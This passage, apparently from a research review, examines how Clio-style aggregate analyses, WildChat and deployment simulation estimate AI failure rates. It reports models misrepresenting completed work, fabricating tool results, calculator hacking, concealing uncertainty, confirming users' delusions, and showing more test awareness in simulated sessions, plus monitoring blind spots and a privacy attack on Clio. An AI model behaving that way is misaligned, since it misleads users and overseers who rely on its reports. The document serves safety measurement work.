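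- Which days does the sample cover? Personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rises from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.
- Did anyone withhold results after the analysis, and would those results have included the behaviour that the simulation is meant to reproduce?

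## What Clio and similar aggregate analyses can and cannot show

Many of Anthropic's figures on Claude use come from Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Anyone using its published counts and descriptions as a realism baseline needs to know how much of each conversation they preserve.

### From a conversation to a category

Clio first extracts *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation such as its topic, language or number of turns. Ordinary software can count turns, but for most other facets, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user asked for. Open-ended answers must be in English, at most two sentences long and free of proper nouns.

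Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with public conversations from WildChat. In one, a player of the Roblox game Jailbreak asks why their crew would want to play ranked three-on-three matches when the top crews are online rather than offline. The player leaves out apostrophes, never closes a bracket and tells the chatbot to avoid generic answers like "sKiLl ImPrOvEmEnT", in the alternating capitals that people use online to mock something.

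According to Clio's summary, the user wants reasons to play ranked matches against top crews "beyond just generic skill improvement". The summary omits the mockery, the errors and the comparison between the two times of play. It still includes the game's name, despite the rule against proper nouns.

Next, an embedding model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k clusters, where k can be many thousands. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster and repeats the last two steps. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated misuse they could carry out without being detected.

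Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small, so a published cluster can combine quite different activities.

A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The Jailbreak question went into the cluster named "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". A model then rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation.

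Finally, a model groups the clusters into broader categories, and then groups those into even broader ones. The Jailbreak question ends up in "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", which falls under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". A reader who saw only the broader category could not tell that someone had asked about tactics.

The whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so a company can afford to analyse millions.

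### How Anthropic tested it

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations by hand, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. With a sample of only 100, the true accuracy for random conversations could plausibly be from 86% to 97%.

The most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations about several topics, and the requests they kept tended to be the more harmful ones. This complicates research on multi-turn failures, which depends on long conversations. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics as of May 2026, and Clio puts each of these conversations in only one cluster.

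Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole Clio pipeline on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, which they had Claude write so that they would already know the topics. They chose 20 broad categories, and Claude generated narrower topics within each one, then wrote a user's request for each topic and the conversation that followed. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

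Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 synthetic chats about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness explains part of the drop, because it made both the synthetic chats and the analysis worse. Some of the 18 categories also overlapped.

These are good results for topics, but the end-to-end test used synthetic chats, each written to fit one category. Applying the 94% to real traffic therefore assumes that these chats are realistic enough to be as hard to classify as real ones. They were probably easier, since real users change the subject. Clio also normally has to generate its own top-level categories. When it did so for the synthetic chats, most of the categories were sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under one that included troubleshooting technology.

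High overall accuracy can also hide large errors in small categories. Suppose Clio sorts conversations into 20 categories and misplaces 6% of each category's conversations, spreading them evenly over the other 19. If all the categories are the same size, the errors cancel and every reported share is correct. But a category with a true share of 0.1% would keep 0.094% and gain about 0.315% from the others, so its reported share would be 0.41%, about four times its true share.

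Anthropic warns in its 2026 guidance that the accuracy figures apply to topics, and that the original tests didn't validate facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Tamkin and colleagues did test Claude's scores, from 1 to 5, for how concerning a conversation is. These scores ranked the 200 conversations in much the same order as human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

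### Using the output in a realism claim

Clio's output can support a claim that simulated conversations have a realistic mix of tasks, languages, lengths or any other attribute that a researcher can put as a question. Suppose Anthropic reported that users correct Claude in 30% of real conversations, and the same question gave 8% for a set of simulated ones. The simulated users would appear too accepting, and researchers outside Anthropic could learn this without reading any private conversations.

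The same model has to label both sets, as with the public logs. Anthropic found that results are sensitive to a question's wording, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It withheld all the results of one question from an outside research group because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions.

The question also needs an answer for conversations where it doesn't apply. Anthropic's example is a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might label someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce a fault for every conversation, including those where nothing went wrong.

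Counting answers from a fixed list is more reliable than comparing the sizes of open-ended clusters. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and small differences in the wording of Claude's summaries can split one behaviour across several clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to describe what each category contains.

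Cluster names also tend to exaggerate harm. Anthropic prompts Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and found that it may call agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A red-teamer who relied on the names alone could build scenarios more extreme than the typical conversation in the cluster.

Clio's output can't show whether simulated users write like real ones. Clio could be used to estimate how many conversations contain typing errors, but a simulator could match that share by misspelling random words, without making the mistakes people make. Clio's first step also removes details such as the Jailbreak player's mocking capitals, and later steps can't recover them.

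Aggregate analyses also omit the order of events unless a question covers it. One user might correct the model and then thank it, while another thanks it and later corrects a mistake. Separate questions about corrections and thanks would get the same answers for both conversations. Anthropic reports an early finding by researchers at Oxford that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as users pushing back. This finding doesn't show which came first, so a simulation could reproduce the association even if its users pushed back at the wrong moments.

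*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) reports that synthetic counselling dialogues do not reproduce the dynamics of human ones. It measures how often a patient's sentiment changes from one turn to the next and how soon it first moves from negative to positive. It also examines each patient turn together with the counsellor's reply and the patient's next turn, to test whether changes in the patient's emotion are related to what the counsellor does. These measures cannot be calculated from a list of topics and yes-or-no answers.

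A test in which a judge tries to tell real transcripts from simulated ones needs the transcripts too. Anthropic could run such a test on its own servers and publish only the realism win rate, and it could do the same with the counselling measures. But outsiders can't calculate a new measure from results Anthropic has already published.

### A failure in one conversation in 20,000

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice after repeated pressure in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. A sample of a million conversations would contain about 50 cases.

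If Clio sorts the sample by task into 5,000 clusters, each will hold about 200 conversations. The 50 failures involve different tasks, so most will be the only failure in their cluster. The model that names a cluster receives 50 of its summaries, so there is a one-in-four chance that the failed conversation's summary is included. Even then, the summary describes what the user asked for and may not mention what the model did. The failures would almost certainly be missing from the published descriptions.

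Using a classifier to search every conversation instead can return mostly false hits when the failure is rare. Suppose 50 out of a million conversations contain the failure. A classifier that catches all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will produce about 10,000 false hits, so only about 1 in 200 of its hits will be real.

Subtracting the expected number of false hits doesn't help much. The classifier would flag 1.005% of conversations instead of 1%, so the researcher would need to know its error rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. For that difference to be even twice the standard error, they would have to test the classifier on about 16 million conversations known to be free of the failure.

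A second classifier could check the first one's hits. If it wrongly accepted only 1% of the false hits, about 100 would remain alongside up to 50 real cases. But language models often make similar mistakes, so the second classifier would probably accept more false hits than that. Clustering the remaining hits by what went wrong might group the real cases together, though Clio would still drop their cluster if it were below the minimum size.

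Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, even very consequential ones, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. A simulated failure could therefore be realistic even if no published cluster resembles it.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that this is a separate version that a small number of authorised staff can use. A dozen accounts trying the same attack could therefore be visible to those staff but missing from Anthropic's published results.

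In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. They also found that the company's existing safety classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, so a count of misuse based on those classifiers alone would probably have been too low.

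Dropping the minimum sizes doesn't remove the 10,000 false hits. But authorised staff can read flagged conversations to check whether they are real cases, which outsiders can't do.

### Following failures over many turns

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious use of Clio so far to study multi-turn failures. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

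They searched for these problems before clustering, so the cases did not scatter across topics. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each problem. Clio then clustered descriptions of the behaviour instead of the tasks. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about 1,140 in the sample), which is about 15 times the rate of the failure in the example above.

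The true rate could be higher or lower. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor, so it missed some cases. The second model could have overrated others. The main evidence for its accuracy is that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement by that standard. If the model wrongly rated 1 in every 2,000 conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their figures as precise.

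The study also examined how conversations develop. Claude Opus 4.5 read 132 cluster descriptions, covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and coded whether the problem grew over the conversation. It did in most clusters. One cluster describes users who moved from initial suspicions to elaborate stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while Claude kept confirming them. When users asked for moral verdicts or let Claude make personal decisions, the problem more often stayed about the same.

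This is useful for designing simulations because so few conversations in WildChat are that long. An auditor playing someone with a growing delusion could reasonably escalate after each confirmation, while one playing someone who wants moral verdicts on a relationship should more often keep asking similar questions.

The evidence is too coarse to check a simulation turn by turn or to show which of Claude's replies made a user more convinced. The clusters average about 55 conversations, and the codes apply to whole clusters. If 30 conversations in a cluster escalated and 25 did not, all 55 could count as escalating. A model also assigned the codes from a summary of summaries, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that the cluster summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

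Clustering helped reveal a classifier's mistakes that a percentage alone would not have shown. The classifier was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but among the conversations it flagged, Clio found a group in which users demanded that Claude call them "Master".

Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, so it can't follow a person who returns every night for a month. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over a year using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The problems became more common in this sample, particularly after May 2025. Because people choose whether to rate a conversation, the rise could reflect a change in who gives ratings, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

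Labels for behaviour are easier to trust when a separate record can confirm them. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with telemetry, the software's automatic record of actions. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. Labels for whether a user came to believe something false cannot be checked this way, because no such record exists.

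Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other researchers can use them to rate simulated conversations. The rates at which problems appear could then be compared fairly, as long as the same models rate both sets and the simulated conversations have a similar mix of subjects. The mix matters because about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

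### What privacy costs in detail

Clio's minimum cluster sizes and vague descriptions protect people who told a chatbot something private, though they frustrate researchers. In Tamkin and colleagues' test on 5,000 conversations, an audit found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor was a model, but it had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples.

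Those tests looked for accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could deliberately cause one. The experiments used a local copy of Clio and synthetic medical chats. The attack recovered the targeted chat's private medical details in up to 65% of cases. It succeeded less often when the analysis included many chats.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be and described protections it was exploring, such as better filtering of sensitive content. In August 2026 it published the results of an outside audit, in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed. Anthropic considers this type of attack impractical because an attacker would not know when it would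 take its sample, and the conversations they added would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and then pass automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who learns about a study from the researchers involved. They also argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to add enough conversations, and they think determined attackers could do it. The experiment is strong evidence that Clio's layers of protection don't guarantee privacy, but it doesn't show that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets from Anthropic's published results.

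Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially, because the Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This will protect users better but hide more behaviour. With a minimum of 500 users, for example, a sample of 250,000 conversations could not show any cluster smaller than 0.2% of the sample. The failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations would appear about 12 times in such a sample, too few to form a visible cluster.

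Some systems offer a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*, which limits how much the published results can depend on any one conversation. Let x and x′ be two samples that differ by a single conversation, and let M be the analysis. For every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers that the analyst chooses. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including someone's conversation raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so an attacker who sees the results learns very little about whether that conversation was in the sample. If ε is 1, the probability can rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the protection is much weaker.

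*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. It begins much as Clio does, by summarising and embedding each conversation, but it adds random noise when it calculates the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model labels each one with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most common keywords and has a model write the cluster's description from those alone.

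The model that writes the description never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a model successfully removing private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes Google's use of Urania on real image generation requests and lists this as one of Urania's main advantages over redaction. But the guarantee protects each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person with many conversations in the sample.

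Most of the detail is lost when the model chooses keywords from a list. If the list has no word for a chatbot giving in after repeatedly refusing, no description can mention it directly. Noise then hides uncommon keywords. With ε set to 1 for this step, the noise in each keyword's count typically has a standard deviation of about 7. A keyword that applies to 300 conversations would remain, but one that applies to five could easily disappear. Noise can also push an empty cluster over the minimum size, in which case Urania gives it random keywords and describes conversations that don't exist.

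The noise added to cluster sizes matters much less. With ε again set to 1, its standard deviation is about 1.4 conversations, which is trivial for a cluster of 1,000. A design like Urania could therefore still report the size of each large cluster accurately, although the published version leaves out facets such as language.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* also reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those from a system without formal privacy. That system was a simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic hasn't released Clio's code. The preference is also weak evidence that Urania's summaries lost little information, since a summary made from common keywords can read well while leaving out everything unusual.

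Aggregate analyses also tend to leave out how often attributes occur together. *SHIP* (2026), which describes a later system with differential privacy, notes that most earlier methods publish separate counts for each attribute. Such counts might show that 20% of conversations are in Spanish and 30% are about coding, but the share that are both could be anything from 0% to 20%. A researcher simulating Spanish-speaking programmers would need that figure to decide how many to include.

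## Testing WildChat as a substitute for production traffic

OpenAI has private conversations, so it can check whether a public log gives the right failure rates. Williams and colleagues studied replaying old conversations with new models. They also replayed WildChat and compared the results with the models' behavior after release. This appears to be the only published test of its kind.

### From old conversations to a forecast

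In this method, called *deployment simulation*, the new model replies to a *prefix*, an earlier model's conversation up to a randomly chosen user message. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then check that reply for 20 types of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as helping with violent crime or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

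The forecast is the share of replies that fail. After release, the same graders assess the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare their failure rate with the forecast. They registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They later revised these forecasts because they had improved their software, but did so before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

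The main measure of accuracy is the *symmetric multiplicative error*, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. In an example from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, so forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio is suitable because some failures are far more common than others. Being wrong by 5 in 100,000 matters much more for a failure that occurs twice in 100,000 replies than for one that occurs 300 times.

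The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts made from private conversations, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Error | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
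| Calculator hacking (pretending to search the web) | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 11.0 |

### How accurate WildChat was

Williams and colleagues randomly chose 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and had the model rewrite the last reply in each conversation. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production traffic. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of 24.4 or 4.1. The difference between 2.44 and 1.75 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00014), but the researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

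Some individual errors are much larger than these averages, which appear to be geometric means and so give less weight to a single huge error than an ordinary mean does. The 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts from private conversations have a geometric mean error of 1.75 but an ordinary mean of 2.6, mainly because of the large error for calculator hacking.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give a better idea of the range of errors. They added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and used a slightly different list of 19 failures. 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate.

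A useful forecast should also beat the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. That guess has a geometric mean error of 1.80 across the 20 categories, which is almost as good as the forecasts from private conversations and probably better than those from WildChat. In their registered test, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that deployment simulation beat this guess overall. Deployment simulation did better than the guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a forecast is most useful.

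An outsider can make the same guess only if the company publishes its previous model's failure rates. The guess is also useless for a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat brought it out at a rate similar to that in GPT-5.1's real traffic. WildChat users wrote those messages to much older models in 2023 and 2024, so an old prefix can reveal a failure that did not exist when the prefix was written. This is perhaps the best argument for using WildChat in safety testing.

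### Where WildChat did worst

WildChat did worst on failures related to tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll list six: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The raw errors for these six were about 37 times larger than those for the other categories.

Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories. These six make up most of those categories, so 3.6 and 37 can't both describe a typical forecast. Most likely, a few extreme ratios dominate the raw figure of 37, while the calculation behind the 3.6 limits their influence. WildChat is therefore unreliable for these failures, but its forecasts are not usually wrong by a factor of 37.

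Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the results were poor because WildChat lacks agent work. About 67% of the conversations in their sample had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives a model little opportunity to misreport the result of a long search.

Dishonesty is also harder for outsiders to detect, because companies generally don't release a model's full private reasoning. A grader that can't read the reasoning may take a deliberate fabrication for an honest mistake. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the WildChat test with the reasoning hidden from the grader. The average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

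This result doesn't show that hiding the reasoning is harmless, because the comparison involved only nine categories and could easily have missed a real effect. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar overall increase, from 3.6 to 4.0 with the additional models, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside researcher could reasonably use WildChat to study whether a model falsely claims to have visited Paris, which is visible in the reply, but should be much more cautious about using it to study whether a model conceals uncertainty.

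### Ranking failures and setting thresholds

An average error of 2.44 is small enough for researchers to distinguish common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty in about 247 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5. WildChat's errors would seldom reverse that order, so researchers could use WildChat to decide which failures to study first.

Deciding whether to release a model usually requires more precision. Suppose a company will not release a model that gives unsafe answers about self-harm in more than 20 of every 100,000 replies, and a WildChat test gives a rate of 12. If that rate is off by a factor of 2.44, the true rate would be about 5 or 29, so the model could be well under the limit or well over it. Sheahan and Carroll's 95% range would extend from about 1 to 130.

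Comparing models is easier in one respect, because WildChat will still rank them correctly if it doubles the apparent rate of a failure for every model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same principle with private conversations, comparing simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 so that faults common to both simulations cancel out.

Even so, WildChat identified the better of two models only 63.9% of the time. That is significantly better than chance, but it amounts to about 13 of 20 categories right, when guessing would get 10. Agreement was also moderate when Sheahan and Carroll ranked five models separately on each failure. The average correlation between the WildChat ranking and the real one was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

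Part of the problem is that successive models often fail at similar rates. For example, graphic violence appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies and 13.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Even a perfectly representative sample of 100,000 conversations would rank the two models correctly only about two times in three, because the number of cases varies by chance. A sample of a million would do so about 93% of the time. Replaying all of WildChat could therefore improve comparisons between models by reducing chance errors, though it would not reduce selection bias.

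### Why the private conversations did better

The private data was sampled by turn and WildChat by conversation, so the difference in users may not explain the whole gap between 1.75 and 2.44.

The earlier example of 90 conversations with 2 turns and 10 with 50 turns shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies during the first ten turns of a conversation and in 50 of every 100,000 after that. Sampling the last reply of each conversation gives a failure rate of 14 in 100,000. Sampling from all turns gives 33.5 in 100,000, because 400 of the 680 turns come after the tenth. The sampling method alone changes the measured rate by a factor of 2.4.

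The real effect could be much smaller, and for failures that happen mostly at the start of a conversation it would go in the other direction. Repeating the test with WildChat sampled by turn would settle the question. Until then, the 2.44 combines the effects of WildChat's users, the age of their conversations and the researchers' sampling method.

Errors can also come from the simulated environment where the new model writes its reply. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment and compared the failure rates with those of its real replies. The model and the source of the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance came from the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment, which isolates the effect of using older conversations.

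The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT runs on. They have since corrected this.

This is encouraging for forecasts from private traffic, but the choice of conversations may still matter for WildChat. The older conversations in this comparison came from ChatGPT users only a few months earlier. WildChat's came from a different website two to three years earlier, so the difference in conversations is probably much larger.

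The environment is also harder for outsiders to reproduce. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat through the same full system, including safeguards, that they used to measure production rates. An outside researcher who sends the prefixes to a model through the API may get different instructions, tools and filters from those in ChatGPT. Outsiders' error may therefore be larger than even the 3.1 measured without access to reasoning. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, real deployment resources made a large difference to realism.

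OpenAI's environment has improved since the study. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 when it simulates GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. Chance could explain most of that error. The figure covers only disallowed content and excludes conversations with images or other media. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation software had changed too much.

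### Later turns, agents and other companies

Deployment simulation covers only the next reply. The user's earlier messages are real, but they respond to an older model, and nobody responds to the new one. The test could therefore miss a model that gives in only after making several small concessions of its own, unless the old conversation happened to contain similar concessions. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But they measured the failure rate of single replies, so their finding is weak evidence about how many conversations eventually go wrong.

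The test also doesn't show whether WildChat users behave like ChatGPT users. Failure rates can match even when the conversations differ, for instance if WildChat has too many requests for erotica but too few from people in distress, and the effects cancel out. A good forecast from WildChat supports using it as a source of prefixes, but it isn't evidence that a simulated user who resembles WildChat users also resembles ChatGPT users.

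The researchers also did not test public data on agent work. Their agent experiment replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a language model imitating the tools. A judge that compared real and simulated endings initially picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model imitating the tools also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. WildChat has no equivalent of these resources.

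The same approach worked slightly less well for a later model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a judge picked the simulated endings as real 42.6% of the time across 54,218 internal coding tasks. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI warns that internal use differs from external use, so these results are a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves for customers.

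WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies'. Its original replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a newer OpenAI model is continuing a conversation that a user had with an earlier OpenAI model. Williams and colleagues say they don't know whether this gives their models' forecasts an advantage.

Sheahan and Carroll applied WildChat to other companies' models, but had no production rates to check the results against. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking check each one for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that simulates whole conversations. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

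This agreement is striking because Petri tests for severe misconduct under pressure, while most WildChat conversations are brief and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs severe misconduct, or that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults such as weak handling of uncertainty. Newer models may also do better on both tests for other reasons. In any of these cases, two tests could rank the same model higher and both give badly wrong estimates of how often it fails in real use.

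The judge may also favour OpenAI's models, since it comes from the same company and may have absorbed similar policies. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed only 5 of 105 pairs. That shows the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another company would have been a better check for this bias.

As of early December 2026, no other company or outside group appears to have repeated the comparison with production traffic. A company with its own traffic could run the WildChat test on its models without releasing any conversations.

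OpenAI could also repeat its test with newer public data. The later WildChat release runs to July 2025, just before GPT-5's deployment began. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response times affect chatbot use, lists GPT-4.1-mini and o1 among its models. If forecasts based on the last months of WildChat were much better than forecasts based on 2023 data, the age of the conversations would explain much of the error. If they were no better, the more likely cause would be who used WildChat or how the researchers sampled it.

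## Correcting a skewed log by filtering and reweighting

Researchers without production traffic can remove some of a public log's selection bias. *Reweighting* means counting some conversations more than others so that the log's mix of conversations matches the target population's. Researchers can take the target mix from an aggregate analysis, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage reports. Before calculating weights, they should remove duplicates and automated traffic, limit how many conversations each user contributes, and label what remains. They should then check how much information the weighted log contains and report results with and without the weights.

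### Removing duplicates, scripts and excess conversations

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a paper on models trained to write users' messages, found one template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. To filter out such templates, the researchers searched opening messages for recurring seven-word sequences, checked the most common ones by hand and kept 384,336 conversations. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) used an algorithm that estimates how much text two conversations share, and kept about 520,000 of 990,000. Papers that cite WildChat can therefore have quite different baselines.

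Strict filters also remove genuine requests. Schneider and colleagues dropped any opening message that appeared more than three times in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which sensibly removed "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", a message that appeared almost 1,000 times. But they also dropped messages whose first or last 25 characters matched those of another message. "Can you please write me a" is 25 characters long, so this filter could drop both a request for a poem and a request for a cover letter.

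Capping the number of prompts kept from a group removes less data than deleting the whole group. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well people can explain a model's behaviour, kept up to five WildChat prompts from any group that shared the same first 100 characters. A cap suits reweighting better than deletion does, because no weight can restore a category with no prompts left.

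Filtering by date may be necessary too. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later WildChat release after September 2024, when many conversations began to look like automated API requests. Removing conversations that followed a template cut the spikes by more than half, but the numbers remained suspiciously high, so they excluded everything after that date. This cutoff removes the last ten months of the log, which would otherwise be its best evidence about current use but are the most likely to contain automated requests.

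Limiting the number of conversations per user stops a few people from dominating the baseline. This loses little information about how people write, because Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat's regular users keep reusing the same phrases. Researchers can apply the limit to WildChat by using its scrambled IP addresses. *RAW* (2026) notes that the released LMSYS-Chat-1M data have no user identifiers or timestamps, so researchers can't apply it there.

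Limiting the number of conversations per user also brings shares calculated from the log closer to shares of users, while most published figures are shares of conversations or messages. An alternative is to keep every conversation and account for repeated users when calculating uncertainty. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this by drawing 5,000 random samples of users, keeping all of each sampled user's conversations, and measuring how much the results varied.

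### Calculating the weights

The next step is to label each conversation by task, using the same categories as the aggregate analysis. Every conversation in a category then gets the weight

weight = target share ÷ log share

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model fails in one product's traffic and has a public log with the following mix.

| Category | Log share | Target share | Weight | Failure rate |
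|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image prompts | 30% | 1% | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Coding | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.5% |
| Boundary-testing | 15% | 2% | 0.13 | 4% |
| Other | 35% | 72% | 2.06 | 0.3% |

The raw failure rate multiplies each category's failure rate by its share of the log:

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.84%

The weighted rate uses the target shares instead:

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 4 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.42%

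Weighting halves the estimate, mainly because boundary-testing chats contribute 0.60 points to the raw rate but only 0.08 to the weighted one.

The weighted rate is correct only if every kind of conversation in the target occurs in the log and, within each category, conversations in the log resemble those outside the log. In terms of the covariance formula for selection bias, weighting removes the bias from differences between categories but none of the bias within them.

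Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because the conversations with large weights have most of the influence. The *effective sample size* is roughly how many equally weighted conversations would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

The effective sample size here is about 56% of the original, so the 10,000 conversations are equivalent to about 5,600. The 3,000 image prompts among them now have almost no weight. If many conversations come from the same users, the true effective sample size is even lower.

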